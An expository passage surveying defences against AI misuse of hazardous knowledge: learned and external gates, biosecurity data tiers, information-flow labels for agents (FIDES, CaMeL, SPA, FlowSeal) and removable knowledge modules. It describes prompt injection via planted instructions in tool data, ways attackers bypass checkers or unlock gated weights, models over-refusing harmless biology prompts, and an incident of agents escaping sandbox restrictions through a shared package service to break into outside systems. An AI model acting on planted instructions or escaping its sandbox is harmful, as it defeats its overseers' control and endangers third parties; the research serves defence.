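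The difference from RMU was clearer when the models had to write out their answers. The RMU model seldom refused and was usually wrong, yet 13.8% of its responses to hazardous questions contained usable hazardous detail, compared with 6.9% for Token Inoculation. To test whether hazardous knowledge helps a model tell hazardous questions from benign ones, the researchers varied how many of the hazardous training answers were correct. Models that retained more of this knowledge distinguished the questions better, with a moderate correlation of 0.54 over 24 runs.

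Rathi and Radford's filtered models learned to refuse medical questions more readily than unfiltered ones, which seems to contradict this. But those models had to refuse a whole subject, whereas refusing only part of virology requires distinguishing between virology questions.

A learned permission can also control how a model uses material in its context. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *PERMIT* that ordinary access control decides whether a document reaches the model but not how the model uses it. They found that permission instructions shift a model's activations in a small number of consistent directions. In one model, 13 of 3,584 dimensions accounted for 80% of the variation. PERMIT adjusts the activations along such directions to match the user's permission level, without changing the model's weights. On records from a simulated medical organisation, between 0% and 2.5% of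 its outputs disclosed something the user was not allowed to see.

All these methods depend on the developer controlling the software around the model. Someone who holds the weights can write the system prompt, insert the marker or switch off the adjustment. El Feghali, Patel and colleagues (2026) write in *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* that such a person can often unlock the behaviour without the key by fine-tuning on a few demonstrations, because a password in the prompt is only more input text. They propose putting the key in the arrangement of the weights instead. The key is a list of attention heads and neurons to swap between layers, affecting about 5% of the parameters. The model works normally without the swaps, and making them turns it into a second model with extra abilities.

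El Feghali and colleagues trained versions with 180 million and 650 million parameters, using harmless stand-ins for hazardous knowledge. The smaller model recalled all 400 invented biographies it had learned when given the key, and none without it. They report that the lock resists attempts to extract the knowledge by fine-tuning, which would make it the only gate described here that still works after the weights are published. But every copy still contains the restricted knowledge, and if the key leaked, a developer could not change the lock on published copies.

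### A check outside the model

An external check screens the request, the answer or both, and determines separately from the model whether to release the answer. The developer can update the check in an afternoon without retraining the model, and a user who talks the model into answering still has to get the answer past the check. Wybitul considers this the most practical option.

In *Role-Conditioned Refusals*, Klisura, Khoury and colleagues (2025) compared external and learned checks on database queries, where ordinary code can establish the right decision for every request. They gave each database four roles with progressively less access. In one design, the model read the policy and decided whether to allow the request. In another, one model wrote the query and a second checked it against the policy. In a third, they fine-tuned models to apply permissions directly. The table gives Mistral-7B's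 F1 scores for refusals, which combine the share of refusals that were correct with the share of required refusals that the system made. A perfect score is 1.

| Design | Spider databases | BIRD databases |
|---|---|---|
| One model decides | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Second model checks | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| Fine-tuned model | 0.93 | 0.66 |

The fine-tuned model scored highest on Spider, which it was trained on, but its score fell sharply on the BIRD databases, which were not in its training data. The separate checker needed no training, came close to the fine-tuned model on Spider and clearly beat it on BIRD. For an institute whose policies change, doing well on unfamiliar data probably matters more than getting the best score on familiar data. Every design did worse with long policies. A version of the two-step system that used GPT-4o-mini fell from 0.90 on short policies to 0.69 on long ones.

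External checks also have weaknesses. Developers usually make the checker smaller than the main model to avoid slowing down replies, and an attacker can exploit the gap by phrasing requests in ways the main model can interpret but the checker cannot. The checker must also identify the topic correctly. When Li, Liu and colleagues used a small classifier to identify the permission each question required, accuracy for authorised users fell by 13 to 14 points on MMLU, presumably because the classifier often confused the 57 subjects. On WMDP, which has three subjects, it fell by less than 3 points. Finer access tiers therefore lead to more access errors, including for authorised users.

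Neither a learned permission nor a classifier gives a guarantee, which is why some researchers turn to formal clearance models.

### Keeping the data where it is

A third option is to gate a data store that the model has to query. This assumes that the model's weights don't already contain the knowledge, so it works best for new or unpublished data. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes five Biosecurity Data Levels, which grade data by what a biological AI model could learn from it.

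| Level | What the data could teach a model | Main control |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Everything else in biology | None required |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect eukaryotes | Managed access, with logs and download limits |
| BDL-2 | Traits such as host range, in virus families that could cause animal pandemics | Accredited identity and hardware keys |
| BDL-3 | Transmissibility, virulence or immune evasion, in families likely to infect humans | Approval of each use, in a trusted research environment |
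| BDL-4 | Enhanced forms of those traits, in families that could cause human pandemics | Screening in advance, in a trusted research environment |

In a trusted research environment, researchers send their code to the data instead of receiving a copy of it. The code runs on isolated machines with no inbound internet connection, and reviewers check the results and release only those that pass. If someone trains a model on high-hazard data inside the environment, its weights have to stay there too, since releasing them could release much of what the model learned. Health researchers already use this arrangement for patient records, as in England's OpenSAFELY, but not for large AI training runs. Bloomfield and colleagues propose adding a biosecurity check on outputs to catch dangerous sequences and usable protocols.

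At the institute, the biosecurity agent could work inside such an environment while the staff agent submitted analyses from outside and received checked summaries. Neither agent would need the raw data in its weights. The arrangement would also help removal work, because anyone who wants to train missing knowledge back into a published model needs suitable data. Bloomfield and colleagues cite an experiment on Evo 2, a genome model whose developers left viruses that infect eukaryotes out of its training data. Fine-tuning it on viruses that infect humans made it better at predicting which variants of the COVID-19 virus would escape immunity.

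The levels are based on the assumption that hazardous abilities come mainly from particular kinds of data, which the researchers acknowledge is unproven. They expect measurements of what a virus does to matter most, yet some models already predict viral fitness from genetic sequences alone. If models can generalise that far, controlling only the top levels would achieve less than the table suggests.

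The more practical worry is that access controls would delay the response to an outbreak. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) presents the early days of that outbreak as a test of the scheme. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions for any pathogen causing a significant, ongoing outbreak. But someone would have to declare the outbreak significant, and in the first weeks nobody knows whether it is. Bloomfield and colleagues also want guaranteed deadlines for decisions and a right of appeal, because committees at the US National Institutes of Health have taken months over requests for human genetic data.

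### Giving defenders the capability first

One argument for gating is that legitimate users should not lose access. In cybersecurity, proponents of "differential access" go further and argue that developers should give defenders powerful capabilities before attackers get them. Refusing everyone only delays attackers, who can use open models slightly behind the best ones, steal an advanced model or build their own. It also leaves hospitals and software maintainers who follow the rules without those capabilities.

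The proposal has three sample tiers, and the choice among them depends on how dangerous the capability is and how well the defender can use and protect it.

- **Promote access.** For lower-risk capabilities, the developer encourages wide use. One sample scheme gives start-ups early access and financial support to build security products for critical infrastructure.
- **Manage access.** For medium-risk capabilities, the developer vets users and monitors them. A large group of security researchers might get help with writing exploits, so that they can find and fix flaws in open-source software.
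- **Deny by default.** The most dangerous capabilities go to a handful of defenders at most. A government or developer could keep the system to itself and offer to attack other organisations' networks as a test, so that they benefit without ever touching the model.

OpenAI and Anthropic have both started programmes along these lines. The argument is strong where defenders can act quickly on what they learn, as when a maintainer patches a flaw before anyone exploits it. It is weaker in biology, where a vaccine takes far longer to develop and distribute than a software patch. It is also weaker where defenders lack the staff to use a head start, as many of the organisations most at risk do.

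### Removing the worst and gating the rest

Removal and gating can apply to different knowledge. In *BioTIER*, Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026) sort biology into three sets and recommend a different policy for each. The narrowest, Catastrophe Avoidance, includes protocols for obtaining live high-risk pathogens and ways to evade the screening of DNA orders. They would remove this material from training data and have models refuse it to everyone except researchers checking that the filtering worked. The second set, Biomedical DURC ("dual-use research of concern"), covers subjects such as detailed methods for engineering viruses, and would be available to verified scientists with institutional oversight. The third, Related Biology, would be open to everyone and deliberately includes harmless questions that sound alarming.

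The researchers, from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, turned the scheme into a benchmark of 542 prompts and ran it on 52 models. For users with no credentials, a model should refuse the 398 CA and BD prompts and answer the 144 harmless RB prompts. Refusal rates on the CA and BD prompts ranged from 5.6% for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 96.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Most models answered more than 98% of the harmless prompts, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered only 76.3%, and its mistakes clustered near the boundary. A later run suggests that a model can refuse more of the CA and BD prompts without refusing many more harmless ones. Between May and July 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusal rate on the CA and BD prompts rose from 45.5% to 73.5%, with almost no change on harmless prompts. Developers can also loosen a gate, as when GPT-5.5's refusal rate fell from 67.2% to 52.3% over the same period.

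The benchmark records whether a model answers, but not whether the answer is correct or useful to an attacker. Its results still show a problem with any single developer's gate, because someone turned away by one model can try another. DeepSeek-V3.1 answered 379 of the 398 prompts that models should refuse. Marshall and colleagues therefore want developers to agree on a shared minimum. They also acknowledge that verified access for AI in biology barely exists yet, and that users could share credentials or pass an identity check while hiding their intentions.

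Their policy keeps the removed set very small, which answers the objection that removal hurts legitimate science, though the developer still has to separate CA from BD in the training data. But one CA topic, judging the pandemic potential of engineered organisms, is close to the work of the institute's biosecurity team. If the newly found pathogen turned out to be engineered, the team's agent would lack the knowledge it needed, and the institute would have to supply it from a guarded data store or a separate model.

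## Clearance and information-flow models applied to agents

A guarded data store controls which agents may read a document, but not what an agent does after reading it. An agent that has opened a restricted protocol could copy it into an email, a shared notebook or a public log. Military computer scientists worked on the same problem in the 1970s. Their systems attached a label to every file and running program, and compared the labels whenever information moved. Researchers have recently built such checks into AI agents.

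The checks run outside the model, for reasons Bhattarai and Vu (2026) explain in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*. A model receives its instructions and the documents it reads as one stream of tokens, and nothing in that stream proves where a passage came from. Training can make a model less likely to obey planted text, but an attacker can imitate any cue the model has learned to trust.

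### Labels, clearances and two rules

A label has two parts: a level, which records how sensitive the information is, and a set of compartments, which records its subject. The institute might use three levels, with 0 for public, 1 for internal and 2 for restricted, and two compartments, V for virology and S for computer security. A restricted virology protocol then has the label (2, {V}), and a press release has (0, ∅). A clearance has the same form but belongs to a user or an agent. One label is dominated by another when

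$$(\ell_1, C_1) \sqsubseteq (\ell_2, C_2) \iff \ell_1 \le \ell_2 \ \text{ and } \ C_1 \subseteq C_2.$$

Some labels, such as (2, {V}) and (2, {S}), have no order because neither dominates the other. A clearance for restricted virology therefore gives no access to restricted exploit code. SudoLM's single key could not separate access to the two.

In 1973 David Bell and Leonard LaPadula published two rules based on this order.

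- **No read up.** A program may read a document only if the program's clearance dominates the document's label.
- **No write down.** A program may write only to places whose label dominates the program's current label.

*enclawed* (Metere, 2026) applies both rules to a gateway that connects an AI assistant to messaging services and tools. A hospital, bank or government office can supply its own list of levels.

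The no-write-down rule stops a cleared official's program from writing to a public file. Bell and LaPadula were worried about Trojan horses, programs with hidden instructions from someone other than the person running them. Even if the official was trustworthy, such a program could copy secrets to a place where a spy could read them. An agent that obeys instructions hidden in a preprint is much like a Trojan horse, and so is an agent with harmful aims of its own, but the rule applies to both whether or not anyone detects the instructions or the aims.

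Both the user and the agent must qualify, so the pair may work only at the lower of their two levels and with the compartments they share. A biologist with clearance (1, {V}) who uses an agent with clearance (2, {V, S}) therefore works at (1, {V}).

A system can obey both rules and still protect nothing. The computer scientist John McLean described one where every read and write followed the rules, but any user could ask the administrator to temporarily relabel a secret file as public. The missing requirement is tranquility, which restricts changes to labels. Strong tranquility forbids any change while the system runs. Weak tranquility allows changes that don't break the policy, so an agent can start a session with a low label and take on a higher one when it reads something sensitive. Its clearance, the highest label it may read, stays fixed unless someone raises it.

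### When an agent combines sources

An agent seldom copies a single document. It summarises several, and the summary needs a label too. Dorothy Denning showed in 1976 that labels of this kind form a lattice, an order in which any two labels have a join, the lowest label that dominates both:

$$(\ell_1, C_1) \sqcup (\ell_2, C_2) = (\max(\ell_1, \ell_2),\ C_1 \cup C_2).$$

A label can also list permitted readers, and combining two sources then leaves only the readers who appear on both lists. Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, a guide for developers, gives an example. Alex's agent reads an email from Priya that contains sales figures, and another from Marco, who may not see the figures yet. The permitted readers of a reply based on both emails are {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}, so the agent may not send it to Marco without asking.

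Suppose the institute's biosecurity agent has clearance (2, {V, S}). The table follows one session.

| Step | Check | Context label afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Session starts | None | (0, ∅) |
| Writes "analysis started" to the public log, (0, ∅) | (0, ∅) ⊑ (0, ∅): allowed | (0, ∅) |
| Reads a virology document, (2, {V}) | (2, {V}) ⊑ (2, {V, S}): allowed | (2, {V}) |
| Tries to write to the public log, (0, ∅) | (2, {V}) ⋢ (0, ∅): blocked | (2, {V}) |
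| Writes to the virology notebook, (2, {V}) | (2, {V}) ⊑ (2, {V}): allowed | (2, {V}) |
| Reads a report on a flaw in laboratory software, (1, {S}) | (1, {S}) ⊑ (2, {V, S}): allowed | (2, {V, S}) |
| Tries to write to the virology notebook, (2, {V}) | {V, S} ⊄ {V}: blocked | (2, {V, S}) |

After reading the virology document, the agent can't even write "analysis finished" to the public log. The rule ignores the content of the message because a program that judged it could make mistakes.

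In 1975, Ken Biba reversed the same scheme to protect integrity, meaning how trustworthy information is. Under Biba's rules, a program may not read data less trustworthy than itself or write to places that require more trust, and anything made from several sources is only as trustworthy as the least trustworthy of them. For agents, these rules address prompt injection. A web page has low integrity, so an agent that has read one may no longer send money or change a password. Most of the agent systems below track both secrecy and integrity.

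Bell and LaPadula's rules cover only reads and writes that the system recognises as such. In 1982 Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer defined a stronger property, noninterference: nothing that high users do may change what low users see. If $w$ is a sequence of actions and $\mathrm{purge}_H(w)$ is the same sequence without the high users' actions, then

$$\mathrm{view}_L(w) = \mathrm{view}_L(\mathrm{purge}_H(w)) \quad \text{for every } w.$$

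Agents can easily violate this without copying any restricted text. If the biosecurity agent runs a public web search only when a restricted document mentions a certain virus, anyone who can see the search learns something about the document. Covert channels leak information in a similar way.

### Why labels creep upward

By the last line of the table, the agent can write only to places labelled (2, {V, S}), and the institute may have no such places. Each document can raise the context's label and nothing lowers it, so by the end of a long session the agent is allowed to read almost anything but can share information with almost nobody. Military systems had the same problem. Programs accumulated labels until no single person had the clearance to read their output, and most governments eventually ran separate machines for each level, with guarded links between them. The institute could similarly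 keep the whole biosecurity agent at the top level, but then every useful result would have to pass through a guarded link.

Such a link needs a way to declassify information, which means deliberately releasing it, after a check, to a lower level than its label allows. An intelligence analyst who edits a Top Secret report into a Secret one needs a program that is allowed to break the no-write-down rule. Bell and LaPadula's model does not help protect that program, so the organisation has to trust it. The equivalent step for integrity is endorsement, which means deciding to treat untrusted data as trusted.

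Adding a quarantined second model addresses the problem earlier, by keeping sensitive or untrusted text out of the main model's context. The programmer Simon Willison proposed this design in 2023. The main model plans and uses tools, while the quarantined model reads the text and has no tools. The planner refers to the quarantined model's results by name, without reading them. A summary of a restricted document should keep the document's label, so quarantine does not declassify anything by itself, but it lets the planner keep working with a low label of its own.

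### FIDES and CaMeL

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, built this idea into a system called FIDES. It works as follows.

1. The user's request enters the context with the label "trusted, public".
2. The model asks for a tool call. A policy engine, which is ordinary code, compares the labels of the context and the arguments with the tool's policy, and runs or refuses the call.
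3. The tool returns its result with labels attached. If part of the result would raise the context's label, FIDES stores that part in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name.
4. The model can pass the name to another tool. FIDES then fills in the content, which keeps its original label.
5. If the model needs to know the content, it can open the variable, which raises the context's label from then on. It can also send a question to a quarantined model, whose answer goes into a new variable.

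The planner can also restrict the form of the quarantined model's answer. A free-text answer can carry any amount of information, but a yes or no carries at most one bit, and a choice among $k$ options carries at most $\log_2 k$ bits. FIDES records the form in the label, so a policy can allow a one-bit answer and block a free-text one. The biosecurity agent could tell the staff agent whether a DNA sequence matches a controlled pathogen without revealing anything else, though many such answers together could reveal more.

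Costa and colleagues do not aim for noninterference, because it would forbid nearly every public write after any secret read. They aim for a weaker property called explicit secrecy. Write $d_1 =_L d_2$ when two data stores agree on everything public, and let $g$ be the combined effect of the tool calls the agent actually made. Explicit secrecy requires that

$$d_1 =_L d_2 \ \Rightarrow\ g(d_1) =_L g(d_2).$$

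Secret data cannot change anything public if the agent's sequence of calls is fixed. But the data may have influenced which calls the agent chose, so an observer who sees the calls could infer something about it.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and messaging software. In some runs, the data contained planted instructions meant to take over the agent. With the policy checks off, these attacks succeeded 152 times against a basic GPT-4o agent and 21 times against FIDES. With the checks on, none succeeded against either. However, the checks also reduced task completion. The table shows the percentage of tasks each agent completed when nobody was attacking it.

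| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Messaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, no checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Basic, with checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES, with checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

The unweighted average task completion rate across the four settings is 84% for the unprotected agent, 42% with checks alone, and 50% with FIDES. A better model helps FIDES, which completed 68% of the travel tasks with OpenAI's o1 instead of 41%. Some failures are unavoidable under the policy because many banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which is also how a prompt injection works.

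These results are more about hijacked agents than about secrecy. In the experiments, FIDES hid data in variables only when the data was untrusted, never because it was confidential. No one has measured how much work an agent could still do with a library of documents that carry graded secrecy labels.

CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in the same year, fixes the plan before the agent reads anything untrusted. Girrens and Wang (2026) describe its steps in *SPA*. A privileged model sees only the user's request and writes a program to carry it out. When the program has to interpret untrusted text, it calls a quarantined model that cannot use tools or change the program. Every value carries a record of where it came from and who may receive it, and CaMeL checks these records against a tool's policy before each call to that tool. The records can express conditions that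 a simple order of labels cannot, but security depends on someone having written each tool's policy correctly.

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) states that CaMeL's plan cannot depend on what the tools return. FIDES is more flexible because it can read a variable's contents and accept tighter restrictions afterwards. The paper puts the loss of completed tasks in such systems at up to 30% on AgentDojo, although FIDES with GPT-4o lost more than that in banking and messaging.

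### Agents that remember

Labels also have to follow information into an agent's long-term memory. Bhattarai and Vu describe an agent that learns a scientist's preferred methods during crystallography experiments and saves them in a playbook for the whole research group. If a colleague later asks what the group is working on, the agent may reveal unpublished research. Without labels in the playbook, the agent cannot tell shareable habits from confidential results.

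Girrens and Wang designed SPA so that labels survive in memory. For each request, SPA's planner writes a complete plan in a small language with six kinds of step. Before any tool runs, ordinary code works through the plan and computes a label for every value. A value $s$ may flow to a destination $d$ only if

$$C(s) \sqsubseteq C(d) \ \text{ and } \ I(d) \sqsubseteq I(s),$$

where $C$ is the confidentiality label and $I$ the integrity label. The destination must be cleared for information as secret as $s$, and $s$ must be as trustworthy as the destination requires. SPA rejects the whole plan if any tool call breaks the rule. It also tracks decisions. If the plan branches on a secret value, every step inside the branch takes on that value's label, which closes part of the gap that explicit secrecy leaves open.

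When a task ends, SPA stores each result's content, label and short description separately. A later planner sees only the description. If a new plan retrieves the content, the original label comes with it, so a restricted protocol saved in one task is still restricted in the next.

Girrens and Wang tested SPA on AgentDojo and on a version in which each task extends over several requests. With the label checks on, attacks succeeded in 0.0% of single-request runs and 0.2% of multi-request runs. The 0.2% includes two runs that the benchmark counted as successful attacks even though SPA had rejected the plan. With the checks off, attacks still succeeded in only 0.4% and 0.3% of runs, because the planner never sees what the tools return. The checks therefore stopped very few additional attacks, and they cut task completion from 53.0% to 29.0% on single-request tasks and from 62.5% to 35.3% on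 multi-request tasks. Girrens and Wang acknowledge that the benchmark's attacks only weakly test malicious data that lies dormant in memory, which is where labels should help most.

### Planning around the labels

Kolluri and colleagues argue that such comparisons are unfair to label checks. In real use, an unprotected agent asks a person to approve each consequential action, but in benchmarks it acts freely, while the protected agent must finish without any approvals. They instead count how many tasks each agent completes without human approval. On AgentDojo with the model o3-mini, an agent without labels completed 24.3% of tasks this way, one with basic label checks 35.5%, and FIDES 50.1%.

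Their own system, Prudentia, reached 59.1%. It runs on top of FIDES but tells the model which labels and policies apply, so that the model can plan around them. Before opening a variable, the model must explain why it needs the content and list the tool calls it will make next. It can also ask the user to endorse the content. If a harmless email asks for ten actions, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving each action. With o4-mini, Prudentia completed 73.2% of tasks and needed about 19 approvals across the benchmark, while FIDES completed 75.7% and needed about 37.

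Prudentia lets users endorse untrusted data but not declassify secret data. Kolluri and colleagues left declassification out because whether someone should release private information depends heavily on the situation, so they prefer a separate approval for each release. That seems right for hazardous knowledge too, since a blanket approval for a virology file would let the agent send it anywhere for the rest of the session. But separate approvals bring back the interruptions that Prudentia was meant to reduce, and people who see too many requests start approving them without reading them.

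### A model as declassifier

Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026), in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, hand the decision to a second model. Their system, FlowSeal, protects a person's private records in the care of an assistant. It gives each record a label based on who owns it, and notes which records the assistant has read. Whenever the assistant tries to write or share something, code outside the model intercepts the attempt and permits content $c$ to go to destination $d$ only if

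$$\ell(c) \sqsubseteq \ell(d) \quad \text{or} \quad \mathrm{declassify}(c, d) = \text{SAFE}.$$

The declassifier is a separate model that receives the protected records and the proposed message but not the conversation, so an attacker can't address it directly. It outputs either SAFE or BLOCKED, and should output SAFE only if the message reveals nothing from the records. This corrects labels that have become too restrictive. For example, "Analysis finished" carries a high label only because of what the agent read earlier, so the declassifier could let it through.

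Shim and colleagues tested FlowSeal with an attack that invites the assistant to fill in its part of a shared document. An assistant instructed to obtain consent before sharing still leaked 52.2% of the private items, compared with 0.5% when using FlowSeal. FlowSeal also completed more of the ordinary tasks, 72.4% compared with 44.7%. The researchers then replaced the declassifier with a fixed answer to see how much the results depended on it.

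| Declassifier | Private items leaked | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Working normally | 0.5% | 72.4% |
| Always answers BLOCKED | 1.3% | 0.0% |
| Always answers SAFE | 24.9% | 79.4% |

FlowSeal depends almost entirely on its second model, the declassifier. The labels alone either stop all useful work or let out a quarter of the private items. Shim and colleagues' proof of confidentiality holds only if the declassifier makes no mistakes, but it sometimes misses paraphrases. FlowSeal also hinders honest users. When the owner of the records was willing to consent, it completed 32.7% of the legitimate disclosures, compared with 61% to 86% for the other defences, mainly because the assistant asked for consent less often.

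Hazardous knowledge would probably be harder for the declassifier to judge than private records. A private record is a fact about a particular person, so the declassifier can look for it in the message. Deciding whether a paragraph on cell culture would help someone grow a dangerous virus takes expertise, and the declassifier would itself need access to the restricted material.

### What the guarantee covers

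Information-flow control can guarantee that labelled data in the context does not reach any place that lacks clearance for it, provided that the labels and policy are correct and every path goes through a working checker. Bhattarai and Vu's guarantee has similar limits. It covers tools that pass through the checker and channels that carry labels, but not the harm a user can do with permitted actions.

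The condition about paths is harder to meet than it sounds. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes an incident in which OpenAI's agents got past their network restrictions during internal training and testing with some safeguards off. Each agent ran in a separate sandbox, but all of them could reach a shared service for downloading software packages. They used it to communicate with one another and send requests to the internet, then broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A label check on direct connections would not have stopped traffic through the package service.

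Another limitation is that FIDES, CaMeL and Prudentia all assume the user is honest and concentrate on attackers who plant text in documents. Their policies can therefore be lenient when the instruction comes from the user. In Microsoft's sample policy for posting to a chat channel, the agent may post if its context is trusted, even when some members of the channel lack permission to read the message, because the user is presumed to have wanted to share it. This is sensible for someone's own sales figures, but a biologist at the institute could use the same rule to send a restricted protocol to people not cleared to read it. An organisation that withholds hazardous knowledge would have to check the recipients' clearance whoever gave the instruction. Costa and colleagues' framework allows this stricter policy. Microsoft has added experimental label tracking to GitHub Copilot's command-line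 agent and to its Agent Framework, but the command-line version covers only some tools.

The largest gap concerns knowledge in the model's weights. Costa and colleagues treat the model as trusted and public, so this knowledge enters the system without a label. SPA has the same gap because any text the planner writes into a plan takes the label of the user's request. If a visitor asks the public agent about viral surface proteins and the model knows the answer from training, the context's label stays at (0, ∅) and the answer passes every check.

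One could give the weights a label too. By Denning's rule, each output would then carry the join of the model's label and the context's label:

$$\ell_{\text{output}} = \ell_{\text{weights}} \sqcup \ell_{\text{context}}.$$

A model that had learned restricted virology would have $\ell_{\text{weights}} = (2, \{V\})$, and nothing it wrote could go to the public. The rule is sound but useless for a public agent unless the developer lowers $\ell_{\text{weights}}$ to (0, ∅) by removing the knowledge. Label checks therefore work best alongside removal, with the hazardous material kept in labelled documents rather than in the weights. Bloomfield and colleagues follow this logic in requiring a model trained on high-hazard data to stay inside the secure environment.

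### Tracking labels through a model

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* recommends information-flow control but also states the main technical objection to it. In an ordinary program, one can trace a value line by line to see which inputs affected it. A language model mixes all its inputs, and nobody can yet say precisely which documents a given sentence came from, so the only safe assumption is that every output depends on everything in the context. This leads to an explosion of labels, in which every output carries every label and the labels no longer distinguish one piece of information from another.

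This imprecision makes labels too high, which blocks harmless messages but doesn't leak secrets. The proposed remedies aim to lower the labels while still preventing leaks.

- **Measure the amount.** Instead of a label that is either present or absent, each output could carry an estimate of how much information it contains about each source. A policy could then permit small amounts.
- **Test by intervention.** The system could remove or alter one document, run the model again and see whether its actions change.
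- **Look inside the model.** If researchers could extract a faithful description of the model's internal computation, they could track labels through that instead.

All of these are still research proposals, and each replaces a certainty with an estimate. A document might change the model's output only for one rare question, which an attacker would have good reason to look for. A test that didn't include that question would not detect the document's influence.

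A more cautious version of the intervention test avoids some of this risk. Costa and colleagues cite earlier work that identifies the messages that influenced a response, then has the model regenerate the response with only those messages in its context. The new response can safely carry a lower label because the model did not see the other messages when writing it. The choice of which messages to keep might still reveal a little about the ones left out, and running the model again requires more computation. If a restricted protocol influenced the original response, it stays in the context, so the new response still carries the protocol's label.

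## The case for storing the knowledge in removable modules

With an ordinary model, a developer can lower the label on the weights only by removing the knowledge for everyone. Modular training tries to avoid this by confining each hazardous domain to its own part of one model, which the developer switches on only for deployments cleared to use it. If the confinement works, the institute's public agent and its biosecurity agent share nearly all their weights, but the public agent has no advanced virology knowledge for a jailbreak to extract.

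Removable modules are attractive because nobody has to judge each question. A module's setting depends on who is using the agent, so rewording a question doesn't change it. Training a separate model on filtered data for each group of users would do the same, but every extra version would require another training run.

### How GRAM confines a domain

The fullest test of the idea so far is a method called gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), which Roland and colleagues developed at AE Studio in collaboration with Anthropic. Each layer of a standard language model contains an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a wide bank of neurons that processes each token separately. GRAM adds extra neurons to the MLP in every layer, in one group per hazardous domain. A domain's neurons across all the layers make up its module. The output of the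 widened MLP is

$$h_{\text{out}} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i\, E_i(h_{\text{in}}).$$

Here $h_{\text{in}}$ is the list of numbers that enters the MLP, $E_1$ is the large core MLP, and $E_2$ to $E_N$ are the modules. Each $m_i$ is 1 if $E_i$ is on and 0 if it is off, and $m_1$ is always 1. With four modules, the public agent would run with $m = (1, 0, 0, 0, 0)$.

Where the model stores its knowledge of virology depends on which weights training updates, so adding neurons for a virology module is not enough. Each batch of training text comes from one dataset, and its label determines which weights to update.

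| Batch | Parts that make the prediction | Parts that learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| General text | The core and, with probability $p_{\text{cr}}$, one module chosen at random | Every part that took part |
| Virology text | The core and the virology module | The virology module always, the core with probability $p_{\text{as}}$ |

The core here includes all the shared weights, including those for attention. A low $p_{\text{as}}$ confines virology more strictly but also stops the core from learning the ordinary biology in the same papers. The other probability, $p_{\text{cr}}$, is used to train the core to work with a module attached, so that switching one on doesn't disrupt everything else.

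In the main experiment of Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, the general weights were updated on about half of the dual-use batches. The probability of such an update, $p_{\text{as}}$, was set to 0.5. The paper describes these weights as frozen whenever the model trains on dual-use text, but that is true only if $p_{\text{as}}$ is 0.

### What a compute ratio measures

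Roland and colleagues score their models by loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token. Loss falls quickly early in training and slowly later, so a gap of the same size can mean very different things in two domains. They therefore convert each loss into an amount of training:

$$\mathrm{CR}(\mathcal{M}, \mathcal{D}) = \frac{L^{-1}\big(\ell(\mathcal{M}, \mathcal{D})\big)}{L^{-1}\big(\ell(\mathcal{M}_{\text{BL}}, \mathcal{D})\big)}.$$

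$\ell(\mathcal{M}, \mathcal{D})$ is the loss of model $\mathcal{M}$ on domain $\mathcal{D}$, and $\mathcal{M}_{\text{BL}}$ is the baseline, an ordinary model trained on all the data. $L$ gives the baseline's loss after a given number of training steps, and its inverse $L^{-1}$ gives the step at which the baseline reached a given loss. Suppose the baseline trains for 10,000 steps. If a model with its nuclear module off predicts nuclear physics papers as well as the baseline did at step 6,500, its compute ratio is 0.65. The developer wants a ratio near 1 for every domain left on and near 0 for every domain turned off.

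The fitted curve is a power law, roughly $L(s) = A s^{-\alpha}$ for step $s$, so a ratio of 0.65 does not mean that the model has 65% of the knowledge. If $\alpha$ were 0.1, that ratio would correspond to a loss only about 4% higher than the baseline's.

### Children's stories

The first experiment used two million computer-written children's stories on 48 topics. Roland and colleagues gave a model with 26 million parameters a separate module for each of four topics, and compared this model with separately trained filtered models. The table shows compute ratios for the four topics in a model trained without any of them and in the GRAM model with every module off.

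| Topic | Filtered model | GRAM, modules off |
|---|---|---|
| Deadlines | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Alien encounters | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Bygone eras | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Cultural traditions | 0.84 | 0.85 |

For example, in one story opening, a boy called Samuel hears a strange whirring outside. The model continued the story with a small glowing alien when its alien module was on, and with tiny robots working in the fields when the module was off.

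GRAM closely matched the results of filtering the training data, but filtering barely reduced the model's knowledge of two of the topics. A model can learn most of what it needs to predict a story about a bygone era by reading other stories, even if it has never read one about a bygone era. Modules can't improve on this because they are designed to make the model behave like the filtered one.

Roland and colleagues also used the stories to test the two probabilities, which took little compute. Raising $p_{\text{as}}$ from 0 to 1 improved the ratio on general stories from 0.90 to 0.97, but also raised it on the switched-off topics from 0.69 to 0.89. With $p_{\text{cr}}$ at 0, the core scored 0.98 alone and 0.87 with a module attached. Intermediate values brought both scores to about 0.93. At 1, the core depended on the modules and scored only 0.79 without them.

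### Four real domains

Roland and colleagues ran a more realistic test with models of 800 million parameters. They trained the models on about 16 billion tokens of web text, code and scientific papers, plus about 40 million tokens from each of four domains: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialised code. Each module had 49.2 million parameters.

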